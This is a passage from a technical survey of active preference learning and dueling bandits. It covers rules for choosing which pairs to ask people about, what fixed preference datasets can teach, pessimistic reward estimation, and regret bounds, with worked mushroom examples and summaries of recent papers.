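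One question about each kind of prompt would be enough to avoid the mistake. If both answers favour the better response and the fit limits $\theta$ to its true length, the estimate equals the true weights by symmetry. Random prompts fail here under the strict test of success, which considers the worst prompt. They pass the lenient test because the loss averaged over all prompts is only $\log(N-1)/N$.

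### Three rules for the next question

The uncertainty rule is to ask about the pair whose reward gap the learner knows least precisely. Let

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i\sigma'(\hat\theta^\top\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

be the information from the questions so far, plus a small multiple of the identity so that $H$ has an inverse. The standard error of the estimated gap for a candidate pair is about $\|\Delta\|_{H^{-1}}=\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta}$. After the 100 random questions in the table, it is 0.21 for $\Delta=(1,0)$, 0.89 for $(0,1)$ and 0.92 for $(1,1)$, so the next question should involve height. Statisticians call a set of questions that minimises the largest of these standard errors G-optimal.

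Das and colleagues build their algorithm, APO, on this rule. After each answer, APO refits the weights, finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, and asks about the most uncertain of these pairs. At the end it averages all its estimates of the weights and picks the best response to each prompt under that average. They prove that the reward lost at the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Their bound contains $\sqrt\kappa$, while the bound for an earlier active method contains $\kappa$. For the mushrooms, where $\kappa$ is about 405, this cuts the number of answers the bound requires by a factor of about 400. They also tested a batch version with GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews and with Gemma 2B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and report clear gains over uniform sampling in both tests.

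D-optimal design instead maximises the determinant of $H$. The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, so a larger determinant leaves less room for error. The effect of one more question is

$$\det\!\big(H+\sigma'\Delta\Delta^\top\big)=\det H\,\big(1+\sigma'\,\|\Delta\|^2_{H^{-1}}\big),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope at the candidate's own estimated gap. The best next question is therefore the one with the largest $\sigma'\|\Delta\|^2_{H^{-1}}$. If $\sigma'$ were the same for every pair, the determinant rule and the uncertainty rule would always agree.

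Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the determinant rule to whole sequences of behaviour, such as a robot's attempts to balance a pole. To get a particular $\Delta$, the learner has to find a policy that produces it, and searching all policies for the most uncertain pair is computationally intractable. The learner instead draws random weights from a normal distribution around the estimate, wider in the directions where the estimate is least certain, and trains a policy for those weights. The resulting behaviour tends to vary where the estimate is uncertain. After collecting a batch of pairs, the learner chooses questions greedily by determinant and stops when the chosen questions carry as much information as one question about every pair would. The greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible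 gain in $\log\det H$. Their matrix leaves out $\sigma'$, so updating it takes less computation.

The batches let several annotators work at once, and the number of batches grows only with $d\log T$. The proven regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and batching increases it by at most a constant factor. In the worst case, any method needs a number of comparisons proportional to $T$ to achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, so the theory doesn't guarantee fewer questions. The evidence for fewer questions comes from a simulated cart-and-pole task, with preferences generated from the task's own reward. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward and asked markedly fewer questions than the versions without it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that simple control tasks with synthetic answers are a limited test.

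Volume removal starts from a belief, a probability distribution over $\theta$. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weight of each candidate $\theta$ by the probability of that answer under that $\theta$. The volume removed is the total weight lost. The learner picks the question that removes the most volume under whichever of the two answers removes less, which means a question whose answers it considers equally likely.

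An answer can be a coin flip because the learner is unsure of $\theta$, or because the answer would be random even if $\theta$ were known. Suppose the learner believes that the weights on smell and height are either (2, −1) or (2, 1), with equal probability. Questions with $\Delta=(0,2)$ and $\Delta=(0,1)$ both remove half the volume, but the first yields 0.47 bits of information about which weights are right and the second only 0.16. A question about two identical mushrooms also removes half the volume but yields no information, because either answer scales every candidate's probability by the same factor. It is better to choose the question with the most expected information, which is the uncertainty of the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if $\theta$ were known.

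### When the largest difference is a poor question

Saturation can make a pair that looks informative nearly useless. The table shows three pairs for a person with true weights (2, −1), before any comparisons have been made, when every direction is equally uncertain.

| Δ (smell, height) | Squared length | Reward gap | σ′ | σ′ × squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 8 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
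| (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.84 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The best question has the shortest $\Delta$. In that pair, one mushroom smells better by one step but is two steps taller, and the two effects cancel, so the answer helps show how much height the person will accept for a better smell. In the pair (2, −2), one mushroom is better on both features, so almost everyone with these weights would choose it.

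The uncertainty rule ignores the candidate's own slope, so it ranks (2, −2) and (2, 2) equally at first. Later it favours (2, −2), because answers about that pair hardly reduce its standard error. If these were the only two pairs available, the learner would end up asking about (2, −2) about 43 times as often as (2, 2), even though the person picks the better mushroom in (2, −2) 99.8% of the time. The determinant rule would divide the questions about evenly. Each allocation suits its rule's goal, but a learner that only has to identify the better mushroom doesn't need the exact size of a large gap.

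The slopes also depend on the unknown $\theta$. A bad early estimate can make good questions look saturated when they aren't, and the learner may then avoid them. It therefore needs some initial questions that don't depend on the estimate.

### Asking only until the order is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the correct order of every pair the explicit goal. For each pair, the learner computes a confidence interval for the reward gap. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the order is settled, however wide the interval is. Their greedy algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

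$$D(\Delta)-|\hat\theta^\top\Delta|,$$

where $D(\Delta)$ is half the width of the interval. For example, a pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2 has an interval from 1 to 5, so its order is clear and its score is −1. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.8 has a score of 0.6. The uncertainty rule would pick the first pair, and the greedy algorithm picks the second.

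The greedy algorithm can need far fewer answers than the uncertainty rule. Suppose each pair tests a single feature, $d-1$ of the weights are 1, and the last is a small number $\epsilon$. Finding the sign of a weight $w$ takes a number of answers proportional to $1/w^2$. Under the uncertainty rule, the learner asks about the features almost equally often until the sign of the smallest weight is clear, which takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ answers. The greedy algorithm drops each easy feature once its sign is clear, so it needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, the uncertainty rule takes about 10,000 answers and the greedy algorithm about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

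Zhao and Jun's second algorithm has a general guarantee on the number of answers (the label complexity), which depends on the particular problem rather than on the worst case. Let $w$ give the share of questions for each pair, and let $H_w$ be the resulting information per question at the true weights. The main quantity is

$$\rho^*=\min_w\max_\Delta\frac{\|\Delta\|^2_{H_w^{-1}}}{(\Delta^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

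The ratio is the variance of an estimated gap divided by the square of the true gap, so it is large for pairs that are both poorly covered and nearly tied. The leading term of the guarantee is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that reliably orders every pair. This bound matches the leading term up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $1/(8\sigma'(B))$, where $B$ here is the largest reward gap. That factor is about 1.2 when $B = 2$ and 51 when $B = 6$.

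Other terms in the guarantee can dominate. The algorithm begins with a G-optimal warm-up whose length is proportional to $\kappa$ and roughly to $d^2$. For the three-feature mushrooms and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 30 million warm-up questions. The algorithm also repeats every question from its main phase, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers used in the fit. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing what makes a problem hard than for deciding how many questions to ask.

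The experiments use more practical versions. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Zhao and Jun fitted linear rewards to frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, adding 50 comparisons at a time and averaging over 50 runs. They compared the greedy algorithm with five baselines:

- random pairs
- uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose order is still in doubt
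- APO
- D-optimal design

The greedy algorithm had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs throughout. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the greedy score, which favours pairs with a wide interval and a small estimated gap. Zhao and Jun attribute the levelling-off to D-optimal design ignoring the answers, but their formula for the design calculates the slopes from the current estimate, which depends on the answers.

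They then used the fitted rewards to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and judged the choices with two existing reward models. On average, the greedy algorithm did better than all five baselines at all three budgets, though its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones and some confidence intervals included zero. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the second algorithm, with only 75 warm-up questions, settled the order of more pairs than any baseline after 10,048 and after 20,000 answers. A pair counts as settled when its estimated gap exceeds the estimated uncertainty in that gap. This is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve, so the test favours it. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting 40 nearly tied pairs that all tested the same direction.

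### Margin and connectivity

Many preference datasets already exist, and their builders used none of these rules. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two properties that govern how well such data teach a ranking. The margin of a pair is the size of its true reward gap. An estimate ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the margin, so large margins tolerate large errors. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test pairs. For a linear reward it is

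$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\min_v\frac{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{train}}\,v}{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,v},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is the data covariance of the pairs concerned. In the wood where 5% of pairs test height, connectivity to a test set split evenly between smell and height is $0.05/0.5=0.1$. With the even split of questions it is 1. If the options have no features and each simply has its own score, connectivity describes a graph that links the options people have compared. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, since no answers then relate the scores in one piece to those in another.

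The two properties combine in a bound on accuracy. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{C_n}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $C_n$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$, and the second limits how often the error in a gap can exceed $k$.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea by training four linear rewards on frozen Llama 3.1 8B features, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They evaluated all four on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following prompts, using labels from another reward model.

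| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than both datasets with low connectivity, which supports the theory. However, PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF and still gives slightly higher accuracy. The best dataset also comes from the same source as the test data, so results from four datasets cannot show how much margin and connectivity explain beyond similarity between training and test data. In synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

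### Pairs built from the best of N responses

A common way to build preference data is to generate $N$ responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such pairs if the picker always identifies the best response.

For a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate random draw, they show that the fitted reward puts responses in the correct order, but the size of each fitted gap depends on $N$ and on the responses' ranks. If one response beats a fraction $F$ of the generator's responses and another beats a fraction $F'$, the gap between their fitted rewards is approximately $(N-1)\log(F/F')$ when no single response is common. For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, this is 0.69 with $N=2$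 and 10.4 with $N=16$. The gap does not depend on how strongly the person prefers one response to the other.

A larger $N$ therefore increases every margin, roughly in proportion. It also reduces connectivity, because nearly every comparison then involves one of the very best responses, and few compare two middling ones. In a synthetic test, larger values of $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons on, $N=2$ was at least as good, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points better than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, the advantage of a larger $N$ disappeared as the data grew but did not reverse.

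Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a larger $N$ suits projects where preference labels are scarce, but it saves human effort only if people can pick the best of $N$ responses quickly, as they may with images. A knockout tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons to find the best response, since every other response has to lose once. The figure they give, about $\log_2N$, is the number of rounds. In their UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. If people found the best response by comparing two at a time, the $N=16$ data would take 30,720 comparisons and the $N=2$ data 8,192.

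The margin formula also suggests which responses to generate. The gap between two responses grows with the share of generated responses that fall between them in quality, so generating many mediocre responses should help the reward function separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF with $N=4$, oversampling low-scoring responses improved test accuracy, while oversampling high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Oversampling high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

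### Response times

How long a person takes to answer can provide a second signal without extra questions. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this signal in linear bandits that learn from preferences.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, shows where response times help. In this model, evidence for A over B starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap $g=\theta^\top\Delta$, with random noise of variance 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches $+\tfrac12$ and B when it reaches $-\tfrac12$. The probability of choosing A is exactly $\sigma(g)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is $\tanh(g/2)/(2g)$.

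Let $c$ be $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B. The likelihood of choosing $c$ at time $t$ depends on $g$ only through the factor $\exp(gc/2-g^2t/2)$. The second derivative of its logarithm with respect to $g$ is $-t$, so the Fisher information about $g$ from the choice and the time together equals the average decision time.

| Reward gap | Information from the choice alone | Information from choice and time | Ratio |
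|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.151 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.099 | 15 |

Decision time provides nearly all the information from an easy pair and none from a tied one. In an easy pair, the choice is almost certain whether the gap is 5 or 10, but the average decision time is about half as long at 10. The information still falls as the gap $g$ grows, but in proportion to $1/g$ instead of exponentially.

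This changes which pairs are best to ask about. For the person with weights (2, −1), the information from the saturated pair (2, −2) rises from 0.02 to 0.66. The information from the pair (2, 2) rises from 0.84 to 1.52, overtaking the tied pair (1, 2), which stays at 1.25.

These figures assume that the amount of evidence the person requires before deciding is known, and that the time spent deciding can be separated from the time spent reading and clicking. Both assumptions are more plausible for a choice between two pictures of mushrooms than between two long responses from a language model, where reading probably takes most of the time. A cautious annotator also takes longer over every question, so a learner that doesn't account for caution would underestimate the strength of that annotator's preferences.

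## Acting on the estimate: fixed data and continued learning

After fitting the weights, a learner can choose greedily, taking the option with the highest estimated reward. With fixed data, this choice can remain poor however many comparisons there are, because even a large dataset can contain almost no information about an important weight. A learner that keeps collecting comparisons can fill such gaps, but every pair it selects for comparison counts towards its regret.

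### How the greedy choice fails

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with four options in a single context. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with $a_1$ and one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

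The third feature is 0 for every option, and its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero, as their set-up requires. The best option, $a_4$, never appears in the data, but the data still provide evidence about it, because comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$ tests the second weight and comparing $a_2$ with $a_3$ tests the first.

The estimate of the first weight therefore depends on a single answer. Since $a_3$ is better than $a_2$ by 1, the person picks the wrong one with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. If that happens, the MLE gives the first feature a positive weight, which puts $a_1$ above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$. The greedy choice is then $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the learner loses at least 1. More comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not help, because they give no information about the first weight.

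The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The printed proof covers only $n$ above 500, but a direct calculation gives an expected loss of at least 0.26 for every $n>1$. The only complication is that the limit on the length of $\theta$ can force the first weight below zero, even after a wrong answer about $a_3$, if nearly all the answers favour $a_1$ over $a_2$. This happens most often at $n=7$, about 2% of the time.

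More generally, picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours options whose estimates are too high by chance, especially those with the noisiest estimates. An option that appears often in the data can still be overestimated. In the example, every comparison includes $a_2$, but only one compares it with an option that lacks the first feature. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to overoptimisation in language models, where training against a learned reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

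### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The learner considers all weights within a distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$, where $f$ is the error bound for the MLE from the earlier section. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the options that policy $\pi$ picks, the policy's score is

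$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the estimated value relative to a reference vector $v$, which the analyst chooses. The second is a penalty for differing from $v$ in directions the data cover poorly. The learner uses the policy with the highest score.

With $v=0$ and a penalty of one standard error, the learner in the four-option example picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. The standard error of the first weight is at least 2, because a single answer carries a Fisher information of at most 1/4. The limit on $\theta$ keeps the estimated rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ below 1.64, so both have negative scores, while $a_3$ has a score of 0. The learner reliably picks $a_4$ after a few thousand comparisons, when there is enough data to tell clearly that the second weight is positive.

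Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward lost by the pessimistic policy is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The first factor is the error bound for the MLE. The second, the coverage term, is small if the data cover the directions in which the best policy differs from $v$.

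The proof shows why only the best policy needs good coverage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy relative to $v$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the learner uses. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

If the true weights are among the plausible ones, a score never exceeds the true value, so the last bracket is at most zero. The middle bracket is also at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. This leaves the first bracket, which is at most $2f$ times the coverage term. Uncertainty about bad options does no harm, since it only lowers their scores. The same argument works with any policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

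### The reference vector

Without a reference vector, the penalty can grow without limit because of a weight that doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the only two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the same first feature, so its weight is irrelevant to the choice, and comparing the options gives no information about it. With $v=0$, the penalty for either option therefore grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. Setting $v$ to (1, 0) removes the shared feature, and the coverage term for (1, 1) is then at most 1.

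Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. In their four-option example, this does worse than the greedy choice. The most common vector is that of $a_2$, which appears in all $n$ comparisons. Both $a_3$ and $a_4$ differ from it on the first feature and so carry a penalty of at least 2, while $a_1$ carries only a small one. For large $n$, the learner therefore picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ whatever the single answer about $a_3$ was, and loses at least 1 every time. The greedy choice loses that much only 27% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the coverage term is now about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the other factor.

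A pessimistic learner treats $v$ as a default and abandons it only on good evidence, so $v$ should represent behaviour known to be acceptable. This may differ from the most common behaviour in the data.

### What fixed data can achieve at best

Let $\Lambda$ be an upper limit on the coverage term. Zhu and colleagues prove that when $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ is at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Their proof uses $d/3$ contexts, each with two nearly tied options and a third to compare them with. Each context has about $3n/d$ questions, but only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of these involve the first option. The resulting answers, about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ per context, are too few to detect an advantage much smaller than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The upper bound for the pessimistic learner matches this lower bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$,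 but also contains the factor $1/\gamma$.

The method needs a confidence set, which is hard to calculate if the reward is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues mention several approximations, including RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so the theory gives a reason for that penalty.

### One round of continued learning

A learner in a dueling bandit can collect the missing comparisons itself. MaxInP (Saha, 2021) is one of the simplest algorithms for linear rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) gives the steps of a modified version. Without the modification, a round goes as follows.

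1. **Fit.** The learner fits $\hat\theta$ to all the answers so far, with a small penalty on large weights.
2. **Build a confidence set.** It calculates $V=\lambda I+\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$ from the earlier questions. With high probability, the true reward gap of every pair lies within $\beta\|\Delta\|_{V^{-1}}$ of the estimated gap. Here $\beta$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.
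3. **Pick two options.** It discards any option that is clearly worse than another, which means that the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. From the remaining options, it picks the pair with the widest interval.
4. **Update.** It observes which option the person prefers and adds the new $\Delta\Delta^\top$ to $V$.

The basket from the first section has A = (2, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 2), C = (1, 1, 1) and D = (0, 0, 2). If the estimate is $(1.6,-0.8,0.2)$, the estimated rewards are 2.4, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4. If the earlier questions also covered all directions equally and each interval extends $2\|\Delta\|$ on either side of the estimated gap, every interval contains zero and the learner cannot discard any option. The learner then serves A and D, which have the widest interval because their feature vectors are farthest apart, at a distance of 3. Their true rewards are 3 and 0, which gives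 a regret of 1.5.

With four times as many answers and the same estimate, the intervals would be half as wide. D trails B by 1.6, which is more than the new half-width of 1 for that pair, so the learner would discard D. The widest remaining interval would be the one for A and B, and serving them would give a regret of only 0.5.

The regret bound follows from the width $w=\|\Delta\|_{V^{-1}}$ of the chosen pair. An option that survives step 3 has an estimated reward at most $\beta w$ below that of the best option, and the estimate of this gap is wrong by at most another $\beta w$, so the regret in the round is at most $2\beta w$. Each question multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+w^2$, and over $T$ rounds the determinant can grow only in proportion to about $T^d$. The sum of the $w^2$ is therefore of order $d\log T$, and the sum of the $w$ is at most of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic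 factors. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a total regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

### Other ways to pick the pair

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) compares the earlier algorithms for linear rewards. The bounds in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | How it picks the pair | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Saha (2021) | Widest interval among the options that could still be best | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ |
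| Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) | Greedy choice first, then a strong challenger | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Thompson sampling: the best options under randomly drawn plausible weights | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ |
| Di, Jin and colleagues (2024) | Phases that gradually narrow the set of candidates | $\kappa d\sqrt{\sum_t\eta_t^2}+\kappa^2d$ |

The second algorithm picks as challenger the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty about its gap to the first option. In the basket with the wide intervals, the first option is A. B scores $2.0+4.9=6.9$ as a challenger and D scores $0.4+6=6.4$, so the learner immediately serves A and B. It learns less about D, but its regret is 0.5 instead of 1.5. The two approaches still have the same worst-case bound.

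In the last row, $\eta_t^2$ is the variance of the answer in round $t$. This variance is at most 1/4, so the first term is never larger than $\kappa d\sqrt T$, and the term is smaller when many answers are predictable. But this reduction cannot last under the Bradley-Terry model, because a learner with low regret mostly presents pairs with nearly equal rewards, for which the variance of the answer is near 1/4.

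All four algorithms may serve two poor options in the early rounds, which matters if the people answering are also customers. Deb and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the learner's performance, based on a trusted baseline policy. They score an option by its probability of beating the best one available. After every round, the scores of the better option in each pair so far must add up to at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. If the widest pair might break this rule, the learner serves the baseline's option instead.

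The learner pairs the baseline's option with the promising option whose gap to it is most uncertain, because comparing the baseline's option with itself would be safe but give no information. The interval for this pair is at least half as wide as the interval for the pair it replaces. The safety constraint adds a term to the regret bound that does not grow with $T$ but does contain $\kappa^2$. In simulations, the new algorithm always satisfied the constraint, while the unconstrained version violated it in early rounds in nearly all settings.

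### Removing κ from the leading term

The factor $\kappa$ arises because the matrix $V$ gives every question full weight, even when its answer was almost certain. To be safe, the analysis treats every answer as if it were only as informative as the most predictable one, which multiplies the width of the confidence set by $\kappa$.

Faury, Abeille and colleagues avoided this in 2020 for logistic bandits, where the learner picks one option and gets a yes-or-no response. They weight each observation by its own slope $\sigma'$, as in the matrix $H$ from the previous section. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting regret bound as $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The worst slope affects only the second term, which does not grow with $\sqrt T$.

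Dueling bandits suit this approach particularly well. The best play is to compare the best option with itself, where the gap is 0 and the slope is at its maximum of 1/4. As a learner's regret falls, it therefore moves towards pairs with steep slopes, and saturated questions become rare.

This argument requires both options to be good. Serving A with D has zero weak regret, because weak regret counts only the better plate. The gap between them is 3, where the slope is only 0.045, so a learner could have zero weak regret while asking questions that provide little information. Keeping regret low for both plates also limits the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even someone who cares only about the first option should control the regret of both.

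Di, He and Gu applied slope weighting to linear contextual dueling bandits in 2025. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the leading term of their regret bound is $dB^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which does not depend on $\kappa$. Their algorithm also tolerates some deliberately false answers, though these increase the bound.

Two preprints from September 2026 extend the result to reward functions that need not be linear. The first, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, introduces an algorithm called GINOP, which picks both options at once by maximising

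$$\hat r(x)+\hat r(x')+\omega(x,x').$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, and $\omega$ is the largest disagreement about the gap between $x$ and $x'$ among all plausible reward functions. Since $\omega(x,x)=0$, two identical options earn no bonus. For linear rewards the regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The leading term matches a lower bound that Li and colleagues proved.

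The proof uses the link between regret and slope. The regret in each round is at most $\omega$. If the slope of the chosen pair is near 1/4, the answer is informative and $\omega$ shrinks quickly over time. If the slope is much lower, the gap and the regret must both be large. Adding up both effects gives $R\le a+b\sqrt R$ for the total regret $R$, with $a$ of order $d\sqrt T$ and $b^2$ of order $\kappa d^3$, so $R\le2a+b^2$, which is the bound above.

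The second preprint, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces SI-CDB. Its first option, $a$, is the greedy choice under the estimated reward $r_1$. For the second, the learner searches over options $b$ and plausible reward functions $r$ to maximise

$$2r(b)-r_1(b)-2r(a).$$

Up to a constant, this is the estimated reward of $b$ plus twice the amount by which $r$ could improve $b$'s position relative to $a$. When rewards are linear and the confidence set is an ellipsoid, GINOP and SI-CDB both score a pair by adding the full width of the gap's interval to the two estimated rewards, but SI-CDB fixes the first option before looking for the second.

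The coefficients in the objective are chosen to give a useful inequality. The two-plate regret in a round is at most the error of $r_1$ plus twice the error of $r$, where both errors concern the gap between the two options actually served. If the errors are small, the regret is small too, and so is the gap, which keeps the slope steep. The rounds with large errors can be saturated, but their number grows only logarithmically with $T$. For linear rewards, the regret is of order

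$$d\sqrt{BT}+d^2B^2\kappa^2,$$

again up to logarithmic factors, with $\kappa$ calculated at the largest possible gap, $2B$. The leading term improves on the factor of $B^{3/2}$ in the 2025 result.

The remaining terms with $\kappa$ can dominate for many rounds. For the mushrooms, $d=3$ and $\kappa\approx405$, so GINOP's second term is about 11,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the leading term exceeds it only after about 13 million rounds. SI-CDB's second term is about 13 million, even with $B=3$, the smallest value that a gap of 6 allows.

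Practical performance may be much better than these worst-case figures. Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with the first three algorithms in the table above, using 30 options, 10 features and simulated answers. GINOP had the lowest total regret after 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. They attribute this to $\kappa$, which inflates the other algorithms' allowance for uncertainty and makes them explore for too long. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that SI-CDB can require heavy computation because it searches jointly over options and reward functions in every round.

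### From regret to a number of answers

Comparing continued learning with fixed data requires converting a regret bound into a sample complexity. Suppose the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of those rounds at random, then one of that round's two selection rules, and uses that rule from then on. Its expected loss is the average regret, $R_T/T$. If the regret is $d\sqrt T$, the average is $d/\sqrt T$, and reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ answers. The table applies the same conversion to the full bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

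| Setting | Answers for an expected loss of about ε |
|---|---|
| Fixed data, pessimistic choice | $\kappa^2d\Lambda^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Continued learning, regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Continued learning, GINOP | $d^2/\epsilon^2$ or $\kappa d^3/\epsilon$, whichever is larger |

The apparent advantage of fixed data, which is needing fewer answers by a factor of $d$, depends on $\Lambda$. If the data cover all directions equally and the best option differs from $v$ by one unit on every feature, $\Lambda^2$ equals $d$ and the advantage disappears. If the data miss a direction that matters, $\Lambda$ is infinite and no number of further comparisons of the same kind is enough. The bounds for continued learning have no coverage term because the learner creates its own coverage as it collects data.

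The other difference is $\kappa^2$, which multiplies the leading term for fixed data because someone else chose those questions and they may all be saturated. For the mushrooms with $\epsilon=0.5$, the first row gives about 2 million times $\Lambda^2$, the second 5.9 million and the third 22,000. Even the third figure is far above the 310 random comparisons that would give a total squared error of 0.1 in the large-sample calculation.

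### When moving away from a reference policy has a cost

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original language model changes these rates. With that model as the reference policy $\pi_0$, the value of a policy is

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each option $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{\eta r(x)}$, so it never puts all its probability on one option, and its probabilities change smoothly with the reward.

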